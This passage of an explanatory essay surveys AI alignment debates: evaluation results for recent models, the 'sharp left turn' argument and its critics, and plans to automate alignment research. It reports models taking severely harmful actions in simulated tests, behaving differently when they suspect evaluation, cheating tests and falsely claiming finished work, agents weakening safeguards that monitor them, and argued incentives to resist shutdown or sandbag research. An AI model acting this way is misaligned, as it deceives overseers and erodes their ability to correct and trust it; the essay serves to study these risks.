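An optimist would emphasise that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. Both also scored better on a separate test of biased reasoning, averaging 1.7 and 1.6 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them, so the improvement appears to have come from training with other aims, which is what optimists mean when they say that fixes carry over.

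A pessimist would start the comparison with earlier models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, averaged about 2.4 for biased reasoning, so the problem got worse in Mythos 5 before it improved. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank the models precisely, because the results depend on details of the auditing system, which also tries hard to provoke misbehaviour. Attempts to break out declined more clearly.

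Even a failure rate of 0% in testing is limited evidence, because a model that gets through 150 independent runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to match the standards for risks such as nuclear reactors. Demonstrating that level of safety would take an impractical number of test runs.

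The newer models may also have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the AISI replay, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that somebody might be checking its alignment. They found that this awareness generally led models not to attack, and that it had increased in recent Anthropic models. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

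Recognising a test can also distort the results in the other direction. In Anthropic's security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model may attack more than it would in real life if it thinks its targets are fake, and less if it thinks it is being judged. A single attack rate could include both effects, so it may overstate or understate how often the model would attack outside tests.

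In the real incidents, Mythos 5 called real targets fake, so it is hard to excuse an attack on the grounds that the model had called its target fake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has recognised a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised a test deserves less weight, because it might not continue outside one.

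GPT-6.1 Astra is a more hopeful case, since OpenAI caught the problem before release. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled a release planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

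For an optimist, this is how trial and error should work. Testers found a fault in a model too weak for the fault to be fatal, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of it. A pessimist can reply that OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and still could not rely on its methods to produce an acceptable successor. Stricter standards may also have played a part, so the decision does not prove that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, OpenAI may have corrected the fault, or the model may have become better at recognising the tests.

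## Whether alignment fails when capabilities generalise suddenly

Tests on today's models are a good guide to later ones only if the later ones are similar in the ways that matter. In a 2022 post, Soares predicted that a "sharp left turn" would end this similarity. He expected some AI to become highly competent in fields far from its training, but thought the good behaviour its developers had taught it would not carry over.

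### Soares's argument, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI's capabilities come to generalise across many fields, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
2. They do so because reality corrects errors in reasoning.
3. Nothing corrects errors in goals in the same way.
4. Alignment that held before therefore stops holding.

Soares uses the moon landing as his example of wide generalisation. Humans reached the moon with a general ability to learn and reason that had evolved for other purposes. He expects AI training to produce a similar ability, because the same habits of thought help with very different tasks. An AI that plays games and one that designs proteins both do better if they keep track of evidence and plan ahead. He compares this to arithmetic, where the same simple rules produce every correct answer about adding up and sharing out bags of apples.

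Goals are different because an AI can reason well in pursuit of almost any of them. An AI that wrongly believes a bridge will stand can learn from its mistake when the bridge falls, but it can pursue a goal its developers don't want without making any wrong predictions. Penalising bad behaviour corrects only the behaviour that developers notice.

If capabilities generalise suddenly, alignment could fail in two ways. The AI might meet situations so unlike its training that its trained habits no longer apply. It might also find that those habits hinder its goals. For example, an AI will achieve less of almost any goal if people shut it down, so even an AI trained to accept shutdown has a good reason to resist it.

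Soares invents a company, OpenMind, to show how this could surprise people. It trains its AIs in video games to follow English instructions and to let certain characters remove them from play. The AIs also answer moral questions well, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. The company has also trained them out of convincing themselves that bad situations are unlikely. After the sharp left turn, that correction survives because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but the training to accept shutdown fails because accepting shutdown helps with hardly any goals.

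### Sudden progress and a decisive lead

People often conflate this argument with two other claims, that progress will be sudden and that one AI will gain a decisive lead over all the others. Soares believes versions of both. When people tell him that some government would have an AI nearly as good as the leading one, he replies that humans broke sharply with the trends set by other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

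The argument about goals doesn't depend on capabilities improving suddenly or on one AI gaining a decisive lead. If nothing corrects errors in goals, alignment could decay over ten years in the models of twenty companies. Nor does the argument require an AI to redesign itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains. A sudden improvement would mainly reduce how much warning people get. If no AI had a decisive lead, other AIs might help contain one that went rogue, though they would help less if their makers had used the same methods and they had gone wrong in the same way.

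Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that human knowledge grows through a loop in which people come up with ideas, select the good ones and build on them. In his account, the sharp left turn would begin when an AI could run this loop by itself in any field. Each discovery would give the AI new options, so it would keep creating situations that its training did not cover. Byrnes would bet that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time.

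A commenter replied that progress should be fairly smooth, citing an estimate by Ord that the computing power needed for training rises as the 20th power of accuracy. On that estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. If each model is only 10% more capable than the last, the methods that aligned one will probably work on the next.

Byrnes answered that this was a different kind of progress. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Language models have improved because people gave them more computing power, more data and better training. An AI that could accumulate knowledge on its own might improve greatly without any of these. The commenter's point is still a good one about the next model, but twenty-five improvements of 10% multiply to a nearly elevenfold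 improvement, and alignment methods that work slightly less well after each step might not work after all of them.

### The evolution analogy

Soares's main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, including through relatives. Early humans didn't know about genes, so they could not have eaten or had sex for their genes' sake. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Now that people understand genetics, they could adopt fitness as their goal, but hardly anyone does. People use contraception and go on enjoying food. Soares notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their appetites with calculations about fitness.

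Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human jump differently. He argues that what most animals learn is lost when they die, so a species accumulates knowledge only through slow changes to its genes. Humans overcame this limit when they began to pass on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

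Pope thinks AI developers have no similar untapped resource, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model and they keep the result. He accepts that progress could become very fast if AIs took over AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects a smaller jump than the human one, and he thinks people could experiment with both processes beforehand.

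His account of human history is open to doubt. Young animals of many species learn by watching their parents, so animals were already passing on some learning before humans evolved. Something else must help to explain why only humans advanced so rapidly, and without knowing what it was, nobody can be sure that AI development lacks it.

Pope's other objection, which concerns goals, is stronger. Evolution selected genes, which set up people's drives and their way of learning, and each person then acquired actual values during their lifetime. A modern human is therefore a new learner with a different upbringing, rather than an ancient human who behaves differently in a new place. Developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network that produces an AI's behaviour. Pope compares people who worry about evolution's record to car makers who worry because a rival's cars explode, when the rival had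 fitted landmines as hubcaps and other car makers have nothing to learn from the explosions.

Nora Belrose, who wrote the essay *AI is easy to control* with Pope, made the same point about direct adjustment in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose*. She thinks it holds for a very wide range of AI designs, not only language models. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares replied that there is a huge gap between having access to a network's internal numbers and understanding what happens inside it. Developers can adjust whatever produces a bad answer, but they may not know which goal the network has afterwards.

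Mowshowitz (2023) defended the evolution analogy in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would rightly be reassured, so the actual past must be at least slightly worrying. He added that if people's values depend on the details of their upbringing, that shouldn't reassure developers who keep training more capable systems on new data in new ways. Mowshowitz is right that evolution provides some evidence, but his argument doesn't show how much, and Pope's objections are good reasons to think it isn't a lot.

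Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and he replaces it with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a brain that learns, an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them. Her design had worked in the test because people who followed their drives there also had children. Once people could remake their surroundings, following those drives no longer reliably led to children.

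Ev chose her design deliberately, so the story removes the objection that evolution was mindless, but not the objection that developers can supervise their creations, because Ev left hers alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes concedes that supervision could make a big difference, but he doubts that it will last because he expects people to build AIs that make discoveries without a human involved at each step.

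Some people deny that humans went wrong by evolution's standard. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that humans are a great success for their genes, and *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* reports a calculation that they are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. His opponent in that dialogue replied that people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Byrnes similarly observes that men don't bid their life savings to become sperm donors. Both sides are right about the facts but disagree about whether to look at the size of the population or at what individuals aim for, and biology can't settle which is the better comparison for an AI.

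*Against most AI risk analogies* reasonably argues that human evolution can illustrate how a trained system could end up with goals its training did not target, but does not show that this is likely. The essay suggests that learning within a human lifetime is a closer comparison. The critics and the defenders agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest, since Pope also prefers this comparison and Byrnes bases his account on it.

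### How smooth progress has been

Pope saw GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as evidence that progress is gradual. OpenAI had reliably predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Garriga-Alonso still saw smooth progress in 2025.

A model's ability to complete long tasks can change sharply even when its average accuracy per step improves smoothly. If a task has 100 steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. An improvement of less than five percentage points per step takes the model from almost always failing the task to usually completing it.

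New training methods can also change particular abilities quickly. Around the end of 2024, developers of language models began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. More recently, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. That improvement came with a single new model, so an important ability can change quickly even when overall progress looks steady. Neither change was a sharp left turn, since the models did not suddenly master every field or stop behaving as they were trained to.

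In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that AIs did not yet run the loop of discovery to any appreciable degree, and concluded that the sharp left turn still lay ahead. Models have since learned to do much more research without help, so his description may be out of date. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), Byrnes still doubted that language models would ever learn in a fully open-ended way. If they now do some open-ended learning while remaining mostly well behaved, that is modest evidence against his view that the loop greatly strains alignment.

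### Knowing what people want and wanting it

One reason for optimism is that language models learn about promises, kindness and obedience from human writing before their developers start to train their behaviour. Early humans, in contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made it their goal. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that models need little data to learn to follow instructions because they already have the concept of following them. They might therefore keep following instructions even when they have much more power than they had in training.

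GPT-4 could already judge sensibly whether an outcome was good or bad. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* treats this as progress on the problem of writing down human values in a form a machine could use, which once looked very hard. But the essay adds that solving this problem wouldn't make an AI care about those values. Soares made much the same point in 2022. He wrote that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that a more intelligent chimpanzee would be no more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes.

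Some optimists go further and argue that alignment should generalise better than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than to know how to get it. A person who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI preferences like this, the preferences will apply to abilities that neither they nor the AI has yet. Byrnes, who attributes the argument to Beren Millidge and Pope, accepts it for an AI that is robustly motivated to help people, but he questions whether that motivation will stay robust once the AI's discoveries have changed how it understands the world.

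In his 2026 essay, Byrnes explains how a model might lose the decency it picked up from human writing. A model that keeps learning needs a standard for judging new ideas, or its beliefs will drift into nonsense. Whatever the standard, the model will learn to score well on it. With enough of this training, he expects "be helpful" to turn into "come across as helpful", and what the model learned from imitating people to influence it less and less.

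The evidence so far is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training Claude on its constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, the opposite of what Byrnes predicts. But Byrnes's prediction concerns far more reinforcement learning than anyone had then tried. Companies could also choose to use less reinforcement learning, or to follow it with more training on human judgments. Byrnes considers it an open question whether more powerful language models built with methods like today's would be severely misaligned.

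### When narrow training has broad effects

Training a model on one kind of behaviour often changes its other behaviour too, which suggests that its goals are not a free setting that nothing influences. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that models which learned to cheat in realistic training environments also became severely misaligned in other ways. Researchers can reduce this effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to cheat as part of a generally bad character.

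Hubinger and his colleagues have also produced the effect on purpose. They trained a model on invented documents describing the habits of AIs that flatter the automated graders used in training. They then rewarded the model for only some of those habits, and it acquired the others too. Hubinger hopes to align models in the same way, by teaching a model what a well-aligned AI is like and then rewarding the parts of that character that people can check. The stories about well-behaved AIs in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues seem to have worked similarly.

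These results count against the simplest version of Soares's third step. He wrote that good reasoning is like a well that a mind can slide into from many directions, and that alignment has no such well. Hubinger wants developers to build one, a "stable basin of attraction" around the character of an aligned model. The experiments suggest that characters learned from text can pull a model's behaviour in a consistent direction, whether good or bad.

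But this pull comes from the training data. A model can learn from real-world evidence that its belief about bridges is false, however it was trained, but nothing outside the training would correct a model that drifted from its character. The basin therefore has to be deep enough to withstand everything else the developers do to the model. Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often have only narrow effects, which suggests that Anthropic can't yet reliably make a basin that deep.

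In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute a related reason for pessimism. Some researchers expect AIs to scheme because a schemer could have many different ultimate goals, while an AI that isn't scheming must have one of a few harmless ones. Counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training tends to produce, and the experiments on character suggest that training strongly favours some goals over others. However, the favoured goals can include bad ones.

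### How alignment could fail without a jump

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger explains how steady progress could still end in failure by considering four characters, or personas, that a model might adopt. Two resemble the AIs of fiction and are less intelligent than people. The other two resemble the model's best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Each pair has one aligned character and one misaligned character.

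A weak model that tries to play a superintelligence does it badly and earns little reward, so training favours fictional characters. As the model becomes more capable, it gets better at playing a superintelligence, until doing so earns more reward than playing a fictional robot.

Imagine that the fictional characters always score 50 points, while the superintelligent ones score 20 in the first generation of models and 15 more in each new generation. The superintelligent characters then score 35 in the second generation, 50 in the third and 65 in the fourth. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but training switches from favouring the fictional characters to favouring the superintelligent ones. Developers who had studied only the first two generations would have learned mostly about characters that training would soon stop favouring.

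This part of the argument doesn't show that the new character will be misaligned. A misaligned superintelligence that hides its aims could earn the same 65 points as an aligned one, so the rewards alone would not determine which one the model became. That would depend on what the model had learned about how superintelligences behave, and on any other training that favoured the aligned version. A model could also switch between the two. Hubinger's 2024 estimate of a 10–15% chance of catastrophe from misaligned characters would be much higher if he thought training would always produce the misaligned version.

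Hubinger worries more about long tasks such as running a company, for a reason close to Soares's third step. Once a model pretends to be aligned, it behaves well in training whatever its real goals are, so rewarding good results no longer corrects those goals, and they can stay bad or drift further. This can happen without a jump in capabilities, as long as the model becomes a consistent planner with long-term goals, which Hubinger thinks a large amount of training on long tasks would produce.

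### Which steps current systems can test

Researchers can test the first two steps fairly well. They can measure whether skills learned in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, carry over to fields where answers are harder to check, such as economics or philosophy. They can also leave a model to work alone for weeks and see whether it builds on its own discoveries. If models became excellent at mathematics but stayed mediocre everywhere else, that would be evidence against wide generalisation.

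Researchers can only partly test the claim about goals. In models whose behaviour people can still judge, experiments can show how far character training spreads and whether it survives more reinforcement learning. A system that learns continually would be harder to study, because every result would apply to the system as it was before it learned something new. Byrnes (2023) raised this problem in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and Belrose replied that researchers could let the AI keep learning in several environments and observe the results. That would work for environments people can think of, but not for those an AI's own discoveries might create.

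Nobody can yet test directly whether alignment survives a sharp left turn, because no current system has been through one. Smaller advances provide indirect evidence. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capability, and did not expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. Mowshowitz accepted this as some evidence, since conflicts would have been bad news, but objected that all the systems involved had similar levels of capability, while the argument is about much higher ones.

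*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. Soares anticipated this objection in 2022, when he said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him and that he expected models to improve on many measures of alignment before their capabilities generalised suddenly. His position is consistent as long as bad answers would not have worried him more.

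He also said that he could change his mind if we gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them. He admitted that this was inconvenient, because people who doubted him were likely to keep doubting until it was too late. Models have become far more capable since 2022, but nobody can say whether they have passed a threshold he would count.

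### How each step changes an estimate

Dana, another invented researcher, thinks there is an 80% chance that AI capabilities will generalise widely. If they don't, she gives alignment a 90% chance of holding. If they do, she thinks it equally likely that something will keep the AI's goals on course and that nothing will. Alignment has a 90% chance of holding in the first case and 20% in the second. Her overall estimate is:

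20% × 90% + 80% × (50% × 90% + 50% × 20%) = 62%

Two of these figures are averages. Dana is 80% sure that reality corrects reasoning well in every field, and she thinks wide generalisation is 95% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't. She considers sudden and gradual change equally likely, so her 20% chance that alignment holds when nothing corrects goals is the average of 5% if the change is sudden and 35% if it is gradual. The table shows how her estimate changes if she becomes certain about one claim and keeps her other beliefs the same.

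| Claim | Chance alignment holds if she accepts it | If she rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Reality corrects errors in reasoning in every field | 57% | 83% |
| Capabilities generalise widely | 55% | 90% |
| Nothing corrects errors in goals in the same way | 34% | 90% |
| Uncorrected goals make alignment fail | 54% | 90% |
| The change is sudden | 56% | 68% |

Accepting the fourth claim means that alignment never survives uncorrected goals, and rejecting it means that alignment does as well with uncorrected goals as with corrected ones. Dana's numbers are invented, but the claim about goals would matter most for anyone with roughly her views. Her estimate is only 12 points lower for a sudden change than for a gradual one. If she were sure that nothing corrects goals, the difference would be 24 points, from 46% for a gradual change to 22% for a sudden one. If she were sure that something does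 correct them, there would be no difference. A decisive lead isn't in the table because it affects how much damage a failure does, not whether alignment holds.

Pope and Belrose reject both the analogy with the human jump and the claim that goals go uncorrected. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* reports that they estimate a 1% risk of human extinction from AI, and Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope puts "pure AI doom" below 1%. Hubinger is much more worried than they are, but his argument doesn't depend on a sudden change, so rejecting the sharp left turn because progress looks smooth would not address most of his concern.

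An estimate near zero requires much more confidence. If Dana were certain of the first four claims in the table, her estimate of the chance that alignment holds would fall to zero. Byrnes points out that people who are certain of failure have to show that every available remedy would fail, while their opponents need only show that one might work. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not ruled out every remedy for language models, although he shares their pessimism about other kinds of superintelligence.

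Soares called alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, about as hard as others humanity has solved. He was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on a way to keep an AI aligned through a sudden jump in capabilities, or to align it afterwards. If he came to believe that researchers had found such a method, he could still accept every premise about systems built without it and expect alignment to succeed.

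## How far AI can automate alignment research

Soares was pessimistic partly because so few people were working on the hard part of alignment. Many researchers now hope AI will supply the missing labour. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, Carlsmith said that whether people can safely automate alignment research is "basically the key question for solving alignment" (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*).

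### The plan, step by step

Leike's plan for using an automated alignment researcher has four steps:

1. AI becomes as good as the best specialists at alignment research.
2. Its makers get it to do that research honestly, and have good reason to believe that it does.
3. It works out how to align a somewhat more capable successor.
4. The successor does the same for the next model, and so on up to superintelligence.

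Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automating the research is at least as promising as relying on people alone, because building a trustworthy AI researcher of human ability can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher and let it help. If they couldn't, the researcher might still make it possible. The argument is only about difficulty, though, and people might run out of time either way. Carlsmith also allows that even unlimited research at the human level may not be enough.

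Under the plan, people can still supervise the research. Carlsmith distinguishes having an automated alignment researcher from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in checking its work. For example, people could let the AI work without prior approval and step in only when they saw a problem.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and fourth steps in more detail. Before each new model goes into use, people and the current model together estimate the probability that the new one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the new model goes into use and helps assess its successor.

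Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, see three ways automated alignment research could fail. The first model might already be scheming and sabotage the research. The researchers might find no solution, in which case they would at least know it and could stop. Or they might produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without anyone intending to deceive. The paper is mostly about the last of these.

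### How much research AI can already do

According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude took over almost all the coding and most of the transcript reading for alignment research at Anthropic during 2025. Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onwards also passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives to job applicants.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents finished, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

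The agents may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 10% to 40% would raise overall success from 30% to 47% without any change in the agents.

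Agents have been weaker at deciding what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that high-level planning by agents was still rare in OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to August 2026. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that these researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap may therefore be closing.

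Agents also oversell unfinished work. Bowkis and colleagues list this among the errors of current models, along with convincing but false mathematical proofs. Such errors matter more for alignment than a low success rate does, because people may not be able to check a safety assessment line by line as they can a proof.

Other estimates measure how much AI is speeding up a whole company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that the gains might not carry over to research with less clear goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports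 that METR's staff are finding such capabilities harder to measure as they improve.

Researchers' own impressions are less reliable. Around November 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A year later, the median respondent in an OpenAI survey would have given up 40%, but this may not reflect a change over time because the two groups work at different companies. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at answering such questions.

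### Experiments on alignment research itself

Anthropic has tested agents on a problem that resembles the one people will face with superintelligence. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for humans who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. The question is how much of the stronger model's ability survives having a worse teacher. Researchers measure it as performance gap recovered (PGR):

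PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% on a test, and the student would score 80% with perfect teaching. If the student scores 65% after learning from the weak teacher, it has gained 5 of a possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it has reached its full ability.

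Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that repeatedly proposed ideas for raising the performance gap recovered (PGR) and ran experiments to test them. Two human researchers had first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, in which they worked a combined 800 hours, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

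The nine agents were all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its attempts. If the two people worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many working hours. That makes the contest unequal, but the extra hours are also the point of automation, since a company can buy another 800 hours of Claude far more easily than it can hire another specialist.

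The models in the experiment were small, and a high PGR on them did not guarantee a useful method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the gains "vanished in production". The agents were very good at raising PGR, but PGR turned out to be a poor guide to what would help a real product.

In a second, more successful experiment, Chen and colleagues tested fixes that automated researchers had devised for ten alignment failures. Anthropic reported that the fixes outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers without making the models less capable. The fixes also worked on new tests, so the agents hadn't merely learned to raise one score. But people had chosen the ten failures, and someone still has to discover failures that nobody has thought of.

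### Hard fuzzy tasks

Leike divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Anyone can check the answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper's results imply.

Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. It is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can reliably say whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed to travel through. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

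Alignment researchers can't put a powerful model in charge of something dangerous to see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate faults. Somebody then has to judge how much the substitutes reveal about the real system. If a company trains an agent to make these judgements by rewarding the ones that humans approve of, the agent will learn to make the same mistakes that humans make without noticing.

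Leike concedes that his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve models at hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, for reasons it doesn't fully understand. But he thinks automated research can achieve a lot even if that problem isn't solved. Several areas already have a way to measure progress, such as performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong training and automated audits for models about to be released. Agents with poor research taste could try many ideas, keep the few that worked, and repeat the most interesting experiments to check the results.

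He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of a researcher's time. If that share is 5% and AI does everything else instantly, the researcher could work 20 times as fast. But judging an experiment that someone else designed and ran may take longer. If it takes four times as long, the speed-up falls from 20 times to 5, which would still be a great help.

A reader replied to Leike that judgement isn't a separate stage that people can check. Someone who writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which odd result to mention, and nobody has time to review them all. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about automated tests for bad behaviour, where an agent decides which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. This objection is stronger than the general objection about taste, because it applies to work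 that looks well defined and that companies have already delegated.

Carlsmith proposes evaluating the AI that does the research as well as the research itself. For example, developers could train a model on physics problems whose answers they can check, test it on slightly harder ones they can also check, and use the results to predict how well it will do on problems they can't check. This method fails if the model deliberately misleads them. It also requires some hard problems with known answers, and alignment has fewer of those than physics.

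### Errors that copies share

Science advances partly because scientists make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. A company that ran 10,000 copies of one model would have more labour but not much more variety. If one copy had a blind spot, the others would probably share it, including any that reviewed its work.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose you start out thinking the model is equally likely to be scheming or harmless, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is harmless. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is harmless double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.1%.

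Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. After reading them you still think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and if it is wrong the papers tell you nothing. The chance of scheming is then:

90% × 0.1% + 10% × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about 50 times higher, although no paper makes a mistake given its own assumptions. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change the answer, but one based on a different theory might change it a lot.

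AI errors may also be harder for people to spot. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Some will be mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a secret test's file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Most errors in 2026 were cruder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

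An example from mathematics suggests how shared errors spread and get corrected when people can check the work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. The error had spread through several papers, but someone found it within a day because whether a sign is wrong doesn't depend on who checks it. A mistaken judgement about whether a test measures honesty could spread in the same way and last much longer.

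Companies could reduce the problem by using models from several developers, though this would help less than it seems to if the models had learned from much the same data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence about a complex system depend on one another. They also suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people could check properly. They don't think existing methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, can yet combine interdependent evidence. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, a judge can follow a chain of deductions to the flawed step, but there is no single step to find when a conclusion rests on ten overlapping probabilities.

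### Trusting the first helper

Hubinger objects that an AI used for alignment research must itself be aligned, which seems to require solving alignment before the research begins. Carlsmith replies that the solution required is much smaller, because the first automated researcher needs only to match top human experts, and those experts can read its work.

Checks designed to find honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones. Carlsmith compares this with reviewing an employee's code. A manager might catch every accidental bug and still miss one the employee had worked to hide. A scheming model could also deliberately do mediocre research when it was capable of better, which would leave no faulty result to discover.

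He sees three ways around this. Scheming might not arise in models at this level, developers might detect and remove it, or they might get good research from a scheming model by monitoring it closely enough. He calls the last option quite scary. Hubinger supports it as a second line of defence, but expects it to work only up to some level of capability.

A model that isn't scheming can still damage safety work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The incident is a reason to keep agents away from the systems that monitor them, but doing so would make alignment research harder to automate, because building such systems is part of that research.

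In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger gives two further reasons for people to keep working on the hardest problems themselves. Automation is gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the research when those problems arise. And people who have never worked on a problem can't explain it to an AI or tell whether the AI's answer is good.

### What each handover costs

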